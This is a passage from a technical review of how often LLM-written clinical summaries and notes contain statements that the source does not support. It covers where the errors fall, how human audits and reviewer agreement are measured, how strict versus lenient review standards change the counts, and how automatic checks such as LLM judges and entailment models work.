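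Unsupported statements also appear when a model only has to reword a text. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three small models rewrite 4.6 million MIMIC notes. They checked the facts in a much smaller sample, with just over 10,000 claims. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 to split the notes into single claims and check whether the original note supported each claim in the rewritten one.

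| Model | Claims per rewritten note | Unsupported claims | Original claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 | 9.7% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 105 | 2.8% | 81.2% |

These rates equal roughly seven unsupported claims per note for Llama and three for Mistral. Both models date from 2024. The figures are less certain than those from the clinicians' reviews because they relied only on another model to judge the claims.

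The models' rewrites left out more of the content of long notes. Llama kept only 30.9% of the claims in notes of more than 2,000 words. Liu and colleagues therefore also had the models rewrite notes in pieces of about 150 words. This preserved far more of the detail in long notes, but the share of unsupported claims rose to 13.2% for Llama and 6.2% for Mistral. A model given one piece of a note lacks the facts in the others, and it sometimes supplied a plausible detail in place of the real one found elsewhere in the note.

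### Where the failures fall

Unsupported statements are concentrated in certain parts of a document and in certain kinds of fact.

| Study and text | Place or kind of fact | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-4's emergency summaries | Follow-up, advice on when to return, and plans for medicines | 27 of 48 unsupported statements |
| Asgari and colleagues, consultation notes | Plan section | 40 of 84 major errors |
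| Hegselmann and colleagues, GPT-4's patient letters | A word or phrase outside the named categories | 23 of 31 unsupported passages |
| Hegselmann and colleagues, Llama 2's patient letters | Medical conditions | 23 of 83 unsupported passages |
| Eminovic and colleagues, thrombectomy summaries | Side of the reopened artery | 45% of hallucinations |

The 40 in the second row is calculated from percentages that Asgari and colleagues report. Major errors occurred most often in the plan (21%), the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). These percentages match whole numbers only as shares of all 191 errors, which gives 40, 20 and 10.

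#### Plans and advice

Unsupported statements are probably common in plans because plans are predictable. Most discharge summaries end with a follow-up appointment and a list of reasons to come back, and a model's training data includes many of these summaries. An emergency doctor may give this advice aloud or on a separate sheet and leave it out of the note. A model that has learned to end with a plan then adds the usual one. For the woman with fever and cough in the invented discharge note, a model might add "Return to the emergency department if you become short of breath."

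Reviewers differ on whether advice that is not in the source counts as an error. Hegselmann's annotators accepted general advice, such as telling patients to take their medicines as prescribed. Williams and colleagues counted unsupported advice as a hallucination even when it suited the patient. When they excluded follow-up advice and statements that filled gaps left by de-identification, the share of GPT-4 summaries without any error rose from 33% to 47%.

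Some summaries add specific appointments or doses to a plan, not just general advice. GPT-4 invented appointments with specialists in 11 cases, including one summary that mentioned follow-up with both rheumatology and neurology. A patient could wait for an appointment that nobody has booked, and a family doctor could assume that a specialist is already dealing with the problem. A letter that Llama 2 generated from a made-up case included an instruction to increase metformin, a diabetes medicine, to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose that was not in the source.

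#### Gaps in the source text

Models also fill visible gaps in the source with invented details. Liu and colleagues found invented names and dates in rewritten MIMIC notes where de-identification had removed the real ones. This error may mostly disappear outside research, but ordinary records have other gaps, such as an empty allergies field or a heading with nothing under it, and models might fill those too.

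#### Small words

In GPT-4's patient letters, almost three quarters of the unsupported passages were words or phrases that fitted none of the annotators' named categories, such as conditions or medicines. Llama 2's letter about the made-up case had one such word, "mild" before "pneumonia", where the source included the pneumonia but not its severity. Such a word is easy to overlook because everything around it is correct. Only four of GPT-4's 31 unsupported passages were whole conditions.

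#### Facts attached to the wrong thing

Other errors attach information from the source to the wrong person, time or part of the body. The words "left" and "right" and the names of arteries recur throughout the thrombectomy reports, and Eminovic and colleagues think this makes them easy to mix up in summaries. A summary that placed the invented note's opacity in the left lower lobe would contain the same kind of mistake.

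Liu and colleagues found that misreading the clinical context was the most common error in the rewritten notes. They also found blood pressure values confused with breathing rates. Among GPT-4's emergency summaries, one described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker, and two others presented a temporary plan from a shift change as final. At Davis, a draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. A search for words missing from the source would not catch most of these errors, because the individual words appear in the source.

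Omissions occur in different sections from invented statements. GPT-4's emergency summaries most often left information out of the physical examination (20% of summaries) and the history of the patient's complaint (10%). A doctor who checks only the plan for invented appointments would not notice that a heart murmur or a cut is missing from the examination.

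## How human reviewers decide, and how far their counts can be trusted

Many of the error rates in the previous sections come from reviewers who compared an output with its source text. These rates depend on what the reviewers decided beforehand, such as which documents to consult and how much clinical inference to accept, and on how carefully they read.

### The steps of an audit

To measure unsupported statements in a set of summaries or notes, a team needs to do six things:

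1. Fix the source text, so that every reviewer compares the output with the same documents.
2. Split the output into units, such as sentences or single claims.
3. Write a rule for what counts as support, with examples of borderline cases.
4. Have at least two clinicians mark every unit independently.
5. Settle their disagreements, by discussion or through a third person.
6. Report the rate with an interval, and report how well the clinicians agreed before they settled anything.

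Even the second step can change the result. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, a study of generated reports in inpatient rehabilitation, split the reports into 1,459 phrases and excluded 269 that were only titles. The 107 hallucinated phrases made up 9.0% of the remaining 1,190, but would have made up 7.3% if the titles had been included.

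The fourth step is expensive, and some teams give each document to only one clinician. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues audited 40 notes from ACI-bench, a public set of simulated consultations with expert notes that researchers often use as the standard for grading models. Gupta and colleagues work for Suki AI, which makes an ambient scribe.

Three clinicians divided the notes among themselves and marked 44 of the 1,878 sentences (2.3%) as unsupported. An LLM judge then checked the same sentences, and a reviewer settled the 150 disagreements between the judge and the clinicians. That raised the number of unsupported sentences to 102 (5.4%), and 32 of the 40 notes contained at least one.

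The clinicians may have missed more than half of the unsupported sentences on their first reading. But the reviewer who settled the disagreements could see the judge's verdicts and may have accepted too many of them. Nobody rechecked the sentences that both the clinicians and the judge had passed, so the total may also leave out errors that both missed.

Another clinician marked 10 of the notes again without seeing the judge's verdicts. The two readings agreed on whether each note had any unsupported sentence, but much less on which sentences were unsupported, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 (interval 0.22 to 0.58), where 1 is perfect agreement.

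### Agreement when errors are rare

Two reviewers can agree on almost every sentence but disagree about most of the errors. For *CARE*, two clinicians independently marked 228 sentences from generated hospital-course summaries.

| | Second clinician: unsupported | Second clinician: supported |
|---|---|---|
| First clinician: unsupported | 4 | 8 |
| First clinician: supported | 2 | 214 |

The clinicians agreed on 218 sentences, or 95.6%. But the first marked 12 sentences as unsupported and the second marked 6, which would give error rates of 5.3% and 2.6%. Of the 14 sentences that at least one of them marked, both marked only four.

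Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. If the clinicians had picked 12 and 6 sentences at random, they would still have agreed on about 92.4% of the 228, because nearly all the sentences would have had no mark from either. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

(95.6 − 92.4) / (100 − 92.4) = 0.42

The clinicians also agreed on whether a summary contained any unsupported sentence for only 10 of the 16 summaries. A per-document rate from this audit would therefore depend a good deal on which clinician marked the summaries.

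The clinicians agreed more on notes written from consultations than on hospital summaries. Of 465 sentences in the notes, one clinician marked 32 and the other 28, including 24 that both marked (kappa 0.79). The source texts for the hospital summaries were more than twice as long on average, which may have made it harder to be sure that a fact was missing from them.

Reviewers disagree even when someone else has already found the possible errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa's.

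### What a sample can rule out

An audit covers a sample of outputs, and another sample would give a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. If many teams drew random samples and calculated such intervals, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval is a common choice when errors are rare. For an observed rate *p* in a sample of *n*, its limits are

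[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In *EHR-DS-QA*, a physician marked 28 of 506 question-answer pairs wrong, so *p* is 0.0553. The middle of the interval is 5.9% and each side is 2.0 percentage points wide, which gives a range from 3.9% to 7.9%. The middle is slightly above the observed 5.5% because the formula pulls low rates upward, and the pull is stronger in small samples.

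A simpler formula, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give 3.5% to 7.5% here. It fails when reviewers find no errors, because the range is then 0% to 0% even for a sample of three.

If reviewers check 50 summaries and find no errors, the result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The probability of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, where *p* is the true rate per summary. This probability is 36% when *p* is 2%, and it falls to 5%, the cutoff used for the limit, when *p* is about 5.8%. A quick approximation for the limit is 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of summaries checked. The Wilson formula gives a higher limit of 7.1% because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the range, not 5% at one end.

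*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) reports no hallucinations in 135 generated letters that ask an insurer to approve a treatment. By the same approximation, the true rate could be as high as 2.2%. The paper also mentions five detailed manual reviews. If only those five letters were checked thoroughly enough to find every error, the true rate could be as high as 45%.

The limit also applies only to letters produced in the same way, from prompts that contained all the relevant clinical data. The paper warns that a model given an incomplete record might fill the gaps from general knowledge.

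### One note in three

Confidence intervals account for the choice of sample, but not for the reviewers' standard. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that sells evaluation tools, measured the effect of that standard in their audit of three commercial scribes, published in August 2026. The scribes wrote 565 notes from the 142 consultations. Models did most of the reviewing, and clinicians checked samples of the results.

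Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched the notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough for a second stage. In that stage, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately reviewed each candidate against the full note and transcript. Both were told to reject a candidate "if at all defensible", and a third model decided when they disagreed. This left 618 verified findings, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) had at least one.

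The 95% interval for this rate is 27.0% to 35.6%. Fox and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly drawing whole consultations at random from their data, because notes about the same consultation share a transcript and may contain the same mistakes. Treating the notes as independent would have given a slightly narrower interval of 27.6% to 35.3%.

The choice of source text also affected the result. None of the scribes received a patient record, and some made up a patient's name or sex when the recording did not establish it. They also turned words such as "yesterday" into calendar dates. Excluding these two kinds of error lowers the rate to 24.8%. A scribe connected to a hospital's records might avoid many of these errors, though it could make others.

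#### The same candidates under another instruction

Fox and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 review again all 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes, changing only the review instruction.

The strict instruction listed reasons to reject a candidate, including normal documentation conventions, lack of clinical importance and "justified clinical inference". The model also had to reject any candidate it was uncertain about. The lenient instruction told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable.

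| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The change of instruction moved 902 candidates from rejected to verified and none the other way. The first column of percentages describes how the reviewers treated a fixed list of possible errors, so 79.0% is not an error rate for the scribes. The second column is closer to an error rate, and it shows that the same reviewers' instructions can change the share of notes counted as having errors from about one in four to nearly all.

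"One note in three" is therefore a result under one strict standard. Its interval of 27.0% to 35.6% does not account for differences between standards, and a reviewer using a more lenient one might find something to correct in almost every note. Two published rates are comparable only if the reviewers used similar rules, and a difference between them may have nothing to do with the models that wrote the notes.

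Comparisons within a single audit can also change with the review standard. Under the strict standard, the share of candidates verified was 4.5 times as high for one scribe as for another. Under the lenient instruction, the largest gap was 1.2-fold, and two of the three scribes swapped ranks. The mix of verified errors also changed. The strict panel verified 4.3% of candidates about text in the wrong section of the note, while the lenient reviewer verified 88.5%.

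This experiment used models, and people might respond less strongly to a change of instruction. But human reviewers have their own standards and blind spots. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

#### What the clinicians checked

Two clinicians reviewed samples of the findings with the full notes and transcripts. They did not know which candidates the models had verified or rejected.

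| Clinician | Verified findings judged genuine | 95% interval | Rejected candidates judged genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician and author of the paper | 20 of 21 | 77.3%–99.2% | 9 of 9 |
| A clinician not involved in the study | 12 of 12 | 75.8%–100% | 4 of 4 |

The first result suggests that most of the 618 findings are real errors, although the intervals are wide. The last column suggests that the strict standard also excluded real errors. All 13 rejected candidates came from a group the models had rated as important, so they are not representative of rejected candidates in general.

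Between them, the clinicians accepted 45 of 46 items. They may have been right about all 45, or they may have tended to accept any error they were shown. The samples contained no deliberately false errors, which would have helped to separate these explanations. In another session, the physician reviewed ten omissions that the models had rejected, agreed with eight of the rejections and gave no verdict on the other two. So the physician did not accept every proposed error, but most of those ten items included only part of the note.

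Neither check could reveal errors that the initial search had missed. To find those, clinicians would have to read complete notes and transcripts without a list of possible errors.

### Whether a clinical inference is an error

Much of the difference between strict and lenient rules is in how they treat clinical inference. Under a literal rule, reviewers count a statement as unsupported if the source text does not contain it, however likely it is to be true. The rule is fairly easy to apply, and anyone who doubts a statement can look for it in the source. Opponents argue that the rule penalises good medical reasoning.

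#### The case for accepting inferences

*Beyond Literal Summarization*, an April 2026 paper by the research group of the documentation company Augnito, argues that a SOAP note would be incomplete if it only repeated the conversation, because a clinician has to interpret symptoms to write the assessment. SOAP is the standard format for a visit note and stands for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician finds), assessment and plan. The group also warns that developers who penalise inference could train models to leave out reasoning that patients need.

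They define a claim as supported if it is "directly stated, paraphrased, summarized, or a medically reasonable inference" from the transcript. A claim is a hallucination if it has no such basis or contradicts the transcript. An invented medicine, dose or procedure always counts as a hallucination.

To test the definition, they had a model write SOAP notes from 100 transcripts and an LLM judge assess the notes under two sets of rules. The literal judge accepted only what the conversation explicitly contained. The other judge accepted reasonable inferences. The paper gives examples from a patient with burning stomach pain who had taken ibuprofen for months:

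| Claim | Basis in the transcript | Literal judge | Inference-aware judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea without emesis | Nausea but no vomiting | Hallucination | Supported |
| Takes lisinopril | Takes Zestril, a brand of lisinopril | Hallucination | Supported |
| Peptic ulcer disease | Symptoms, ibuprofen use and a father with ulcers | Hallucination | Supported |
| Family history of colorectal cancer | None | Hallucination | Hallucination |

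The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% with the literal judge and 9.1% with the inference-aware judge. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%, which the Augnito group takes as evidence that the inference-aware judge is close to clinical opinion.

#### What the experiment leaves open

The fall from 35.2% to 9.1% overstates the effect of accepting inferences. The literal judge also rejected synonyms and brand names, which even most people who oppose inference would accept. "Emesis" means vomiting, so the transcript supports the first claim in the table under any sensible rule. The second judge could also consult a medical knowledge base and look for support in every section of the extracted facts, while the literal judge could not link a penicillin allergy in one section to a treatment choice in another.

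The averages of 9.1% and 10.4% are similar, but the judge and the annotators may have objected to different claims. If two reviewers each mark ten claims out of a hundred, their rates match even if they marked none of the same claims. The paper gives no measure of agreement between the judge and the annotators or among the annotators.

A more basic objection is that a visit note also records what the doctor thought and decided. The inference-aware judge accepted "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist" because guidelines recommend sending such patients to a stomach specialist, but the doctor in the transcript never mentioned a referral. The advice is medically sound, but another doctor reading the note would reasonably, and wrongly, believe that the first had considered a referral.

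Similarly, an ulcer is a reasonable suspicion in this patient, but the doctor told him he needed tests and did not name a diagnosis. The paper's definition gives "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as an example of a valid inference. The sample note omits "likely" and lists "Peptic ulcer disease", which presents the suspicion as a diagnosis.

The sample note also contains details that cannot be inferred from the transcript. It gives the patient's age as 54, which the transcript does not mention. It records a smoking history of 15 pack-years (one pack-year is a pack a day for a year), but the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years, not how much. The judge accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, although the transcript contains no vital signs. Reviewers who accept reasonable inferences therefore still need to check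 what each inference is based on.

#### Summaries of transfer calls

Human raters can also apply a literal rule to statements they consider correct. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 telephone calls about patients with suspected heart attacks who needed transfer to another hospital. GPT-4o summarised a transcript of each call. For each call, two of seven trainee doctors listened to the recording and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

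One quality was freedom from hallucination. Wrenn and colleagues defined a hallucination as information that raters could not verify in the recording. The summaries averaged 4.4 on this scale, but the raters' comments show that they lowered scores for sound inferences. In one call, the referring doctor described a patient with cirrhosis (a liver disease) and an altered mental state. GPT-4o added hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that liver disease can cause. The raters labelled this a hallucination because nobody in the call had named it.

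They also found mistakes that could mislead the receiving hospital. Several summaries listed a medicine as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready. Under the definition, these mistakes lowered the same score as the inference about encephalopathy did, so the score of 4.4 does not show how many dangerous inventions the summaries contained.

The two raters gave exactly the same score in 62% of cases, but the average weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in score more than small ones, was only 0.19. Most scores were near the top of the scale, so the raters could easily reach high exact agreement by chance. The same rater assessed all five summaries with the worst agreement and often commented on missing information, timing and inferences. Wrenn and colleagues suggest that future studies score fabrications and valid inferences separately.

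#### Counting inferences separately

The rehabilitation study counted deductions and hallucinations separately. Of the 1,190 phrases, 71.3% had no hallucination, 19.7% were deductions and 9.0% were hallucinations. Because the two are separate, a reader who regards deductions as errors can use the combined figure of 28.7% instead of 9.0%.

Even with a third category, reviewers would have to decide, for the invented discharge note, whether "Dehydration had strained her kidneys" is a deduction or a hallucination. The written rule for an audit needs examples like this one, because careful clinicians are most likely to disagree about such statements.

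## Automatic checks of whether the source supports a statement

Checking statements against a record by hand is slow. Chung and colleagues report that 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling data from 100 patients to test VeriFact, a system that compares hospital-course summaries with patients' notes. Researchers therefore use programs for much of the checking, and these programs are of five types.

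| Check | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Word or concept overlap | The output, and either the source text or a reference text | A similarity score |
| Claim-by-claim entailment | Single claims, each with the most relevant passages of the source text | A label for each claim |
| Question-based check | Questions made from the output, and the source text | The share of answers that match |
| LLM judge | The output, the source text and written instructions | A score, a label or a list of errors |
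| Signals inside a model | The output, with and without the source text | A score for each token |

### Word and concept overlap

The simplest check calculates the share of a statement's words that appear in the source text. Like the share of new words in the exam answers, this is a poor guide to whether the source supports the statement. A false statement can score 100%, and "Renal function recovered" scores 0% against the invented discharge note even though it is a reasonable interpretation of the woman's creatinine values.

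Some checks allow for differences in wording. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, so "renal" and "kidney" count as similar. Other checks translate words into entries in a medical vocabulary. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that a patient received a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels, when the patient's record lists nitroprusside but never uses the word "vasodilator". The system maps the terms to standard medical concepts. A language model then writes a database query that combines the patient's medication table with a table of general medical facts, including that nitroprusside is a vasodilator.

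*A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023) compared a range of automatic scores with the judgments of six clinicians. The clinicians reviewed 29 generated summaries of hospital stays by patients with HIV and found a mistake in 18% of the conditions, medicines and actions mentioned. Scores developed for ordinary text correlated well with the clinicians' judgments, but they gave too much weight to how much of a summary was copied word for word from the notes. Copying is a less useful sign of accuracy with current models, which reword more.

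Many overlap scores compare the output with a reference text written by a person, so they change with the choice of reference, as the relevance scores in ArchEHR-QA did.

Because similarity scores don't judge single statements, researchers usually report how well the scores correlate with experts' ratings. There appears to be no recent figure for statement-by-statement agreement with clinicians on patient records. In the pilot study *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, BERTScore correlated with experts' opinions better than LLM judges did. However, the experts rated general qualities such as completeness and relevance, and a summary can be complete and relevant but still contain an invented dose.

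### Single claims and entailment

An entailment model takes a passage and a statement and estimates three probabilities: that the passage implies the statement, that it contradicts the statement, and that it does neither. Researchers turn these into different scores. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* defines "factual consistency" as the probability that the passage does not contradict the statement, and "factual precision" as the probability that the passage implies it. The invented note neither implies nor contradicts "She smokes", so that statement should score high on consistency and low on precision. A summary full of unsupported statements could therefore get a high consistency score.

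A patient's record is usually too long to compare with every claim at once, so the system first has to find the relevant passages. VeriFact works in four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 70B splits the summary into single claims. Alternatively, a simpler program splits it into sentences.
2. The system splits all the patient's other notes in the same way and stores the results as facts, with the type and time of each note.
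3. For each claim, a search retrieves up to 50 facts with similar meaning or wording, and a ranking model can then reorder the candidates.
4. Llama compares the claim with those facts, labels it Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed, and gives a reason.

The last step uses an LLM judge to check entailment. Chung and colleagues tested the system on two hospital-course narratives for each of 100 MIMIC-III patients, one written by the patient's doctor and one by Llama. Three clinicians labelled each sentence and claim, and the majority label became the standard. When all three chose different labels, further physicians decided. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), was released in August 2026 and contains 13,070 sentences and claims. The results below are from the January 2025 version, which had 13,290.

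#### Agreement with clinicians

For the narratives written by Llama, VeriFact's best agreement with the standard was 92.7% for sentences and 88.8% for claims. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. The article published in *NEJM AI* in December 2025 gives a slightly higher best figure of 93.2%. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) cites this higher figure.

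VeriFact agreed with a consensus of clinicians on 92.7% of sentences, while clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of claims. Chung and colleagues suggest from these figures that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at checking facts. But the comparison mixes sentences with claims, and a consensus is easier to agree with because it contains fewer mistakes than any one clinician's labels.

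A rough calculation can adjust for this. Suppose that there are only two labels and each clinician independently chooses the right one with probability *a*. Two clinicians then agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

For this to equal 88.5%, *a* must be about 94%, and for it to equal 84.7%, about 92%. On these assumptions, a typical clinician would label claims more accurately than VeriFact (94% against 88.8%) and sentences about equally well (92% against 92.7%). Clinicians probably share some mistakes, so the true values of *a* may be lower.

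As with human reviewers, high overall agreement can hide disagreement about the errors. In the paper's worked example, 27 of 30 claims were labelled Supported, so a program that gave every claim that label would match 90% of the labels. The clinicians' labels are also least reliable for the errors. Among Llama's claims that at least one clinician had marked Not Supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34.0% of the time. The clinicians probably split two to one on most of these claims, since in such a split one of the three pairs agrees, or 33.3%.

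VeriFact did worse on the doctors' narratives, which contain information from outside the available notes. Even with Not Supported and Not Addressed merged into one label, its labels matched the standard for 79.2% of claims and 78.5% of sentences. Chung and colleagues warn that it may also do worse when a doctor edits a generated draft to add details that are not in the record.

#### Errors in splitting

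Splitting sentences into separate claims can create false ones. One of Llama's narratives listed several tests, including an ultrasound of the heart, and then several conditions that the tests had not found, including an infection around the eye. Splitting produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which makes no medical sense. Using whole sentences avoids this error, but many sentences in the doctors' narratives were fragments or instructions, and 19.8% made no checkable statement.

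#### Other figures for claim checks

*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) describes FAIRSUMEVAL, which also splits discharge summaries into facts and looks for evidence of each. Claude Opus 4.6 checked a sample of these facts without seeing FAIRSUMEVAL's labels and agreed with 88.0% of them. Two models can make the same mistake, so this figure cannot replace a measure of agreement with clinicians. The detector used on Mount Sinai's summaries agreed with physicians more often than VeriFact did, but the comparison covered only five summaries.

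Agreement can be similar when the source is much shorter than a patient's record. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 judged whether web pages supported general medical statements. It matched the majority view of three doctors on 88.0% of 284 statement-page pairs.

### Questions generated from the output

A question-based check treats each detail in a summary as the answer to a question and tests whether the source text gives the same answer. *PlainQAFact* (2025) uses this method on plain-language summaries of biomedical abstracts. For each key phrase in the summary, the program writes a question that the phrase answers, then discards poor questions. A question-answering model answers the remaining questions from the abstract, and the program measures how closely the model's answers match the original phrases.

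Suppose a summary of the invented note contains the statement "Her fever resolved by the fourth day." The program might choose "the fourth day" as the key phrase and write the question "When did her fever resolve?" The answer from the note is "by the second day", so the mismatch reveals the error.

This only works if the question is sound. A faulty question can cause a false alarm, hide an error or leave a statement unchecked:

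- **The question is too vague.** From "She went home with oral antibiotics", the program might write "Which antibiotics did she have?" The answer from the note could be "ceftriaxone and azithromycin", which she received in hospital. The answers differ, so a correct statement looks wrong.
- **The question assumes the error.** From "She went home with a fever on day four", the program might write "When did she go home with a fever?" The answer from the note is "day four", which matches, and the false statement about the fever passes.
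- **The source text cannot answer the question.** A careful model replies that the answer is missing. If the summary invented the detail, that reply correctly exposes it. If the program worded the question badly, the same reply counts against a supported statement.

A common filter is to have the model first answer each question from the summary and to discard the question if the answer is not the original phrase. This would catch many garbled questions, but not the one about going home with a fever, because the summary does give "day four" as the answer. When a question is discarded, the statement it was meant to check goes unchecked unless another question covers it.

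The answering model can also accept a passage that does not answer the question, as GPT-4o did with the feeding-tube report. Comparing the answers has the same problems as measuring word overlap, since "afebrile" and "no fever" mean the same thing but share no words.

Summaries for patients often explain terms that the source text leaves unexplained. *PlainQAFact* scores these explanations separately and lets the model check them against medical textbooks as well as the source. With a patient's record, the textbooks would help check a definition of creatinine, but they could also make a usual dose look supported when nobody had prescribed it.

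There appears to be no published figure for how often question-based checks agree with clinicians on patient records.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge can follow written instructions to assess a whole summary at once. It can accept paraphrases and use medical knowledge, but its verdicts depend on the model, the wording of the instructions and the question it is given.

The most favourable results often concern overall quality. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3-mini graded summaries of patient records on nine qualities. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians' scores. It took 22 seconds per summary, while a physician took about ten minutes. Accuracy was only one of the nine qualities, so the correlation does not show how many unsupported statements o3-mini would find.

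*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports a kappa of 0.81 between a jury of several models and the majority vote of seven physicians. The jury checked the summary for key facts that clinicians had chosen. It therefore measured omissions, and searching a short summary is easier than searching a record for support.

Judges do worse when they have to find errors. In November 2026, Pakull and colleagues published tests of six openly available models on German hospital documents. For one task, experts had marked the errors in letters that explained a tumour board's treatment recommendations to patients.

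- A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 found 90% of the major and critical errors, with an interval for missed errors of 5% to 18%. It also raised many false alarms, and its chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.52, the lowest of any judge tested.
- A Qwen3 model that reasons before answering raised fewer false alarms but found only 62% of the errors.
- Google's MedGemma, which is adapted for medicine, found 13% when its instructions included detailed rules.

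Adding examples to the instructions raised one judge's error detection rate by 16.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 14.8 points. Verdicts also differed between repeated runs on about 6% to 10% of items, depending on the judge.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rated the accuracy of report summaries too high far more often than too low. When it compared pairs of discharge summaries, it chose the one written by a person 66.3% of the time, while clinicians did so 84.6% of the time. A judge with this bias could make models look better than doctors in a comparison of their summaries.

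Pakull and colleagues tested only models that a hospital can run on its own computers, because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. The strongest commercial models may do better. But *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* found similar problems in six other judges, tested on summaries for radiologists. The judges' consistency with radiologists in detecting hallucinations ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, which the paper calls rather low. They missed some real hallucinations and reported some that did not exist.

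### Signals from inside the model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If a word in a summary comes from the record, the model should usually give that word a higher probability when its input includes the record. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao and colleagues, May 2026) uses this difference in probability to look for unsupported text, whoever wrote it.

A language model reads the summary twice, once after the source text and once without it. For each token, the program compares the two probabilities:

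log(probability with the source text) − log(probability without it)

For example, the word "six" in "repeat the chest X-ray in six weeks" might have a probability of 0.80 with the invented note and 0.10 without it. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 2.1, which suggests that the word came from the note. If "mild" before "pneumonia" had a probability of 0.05 with and without the note, the difference would be zero.

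The program also records how much attention the model gives to the source text and how likely the neighbouring words are. This produces up to 454 measurements per token for the smaller models and 886 for the larger ones. Xiao and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a separate, much smaller classifier to turn the measurements into a score from 0 to 1. The classifier learns from the patient letters by doctors and models, in which two medical students marked the unsupported passages.

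#### Detection scores

Xiao and colleagues mainly report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported tokens that the method flags. The area is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect method scores 1, while random guessing scores about the share of all tokens that are unsupported.

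| Letters and model used | Random guessing | Best of eight other methods | Reverse Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' letters, Mistral 7B | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Doctors' letters, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Models' letters, Mistral 7B | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Models' letters, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Reverse Probing did best in every row, but its advantage was much smaller on the letters written by the models, which are closer to what a hospital would want to check. Results on these letters look better by another common measure, the probability that a random unsupported token scores higher than a random supported one. With one model, this probability was 0.94, while the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.29.

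The difference arises because unsupported tokens are rare. Suppose 205 of 10,000 tokens are unsupported, and a method flags 80% of them and 10% of the supported tokens. It flags 164 unsupported tokens and about 980 supported ones, so only 14% of its flags are correct.

The test sets were also small. Xiao and colleagues kept a fifth of the letters for testing, so about 20 of the 100 letters written by models were in the test data, with some 23 unsupported passages. The 100 letters describe only 20 hospital stays, and the researchers treated each pair of source text and letter as a separate case. Letters about the same stay could therefore have been in both the training and test data, which would make the scores too high.

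The method processed 100 letters in under 20 minutes, compared with seven to eight hours for methods that generate many new texts. It needs access to a model's internal calculations, which companies generally do not provide for commercial models. It may also miss false statements that use a detail from the note in the wrong context. For example, the note makes the drug's name more likely in the false statement "She went home on intravenous ceftriaxone". Xiao and colleagues did not break down their results by type of error. Their labels came from medical students, so they did not measure agreement with practising clinicians.

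### Why clinical text is difficult to check

#### Negation and certainty

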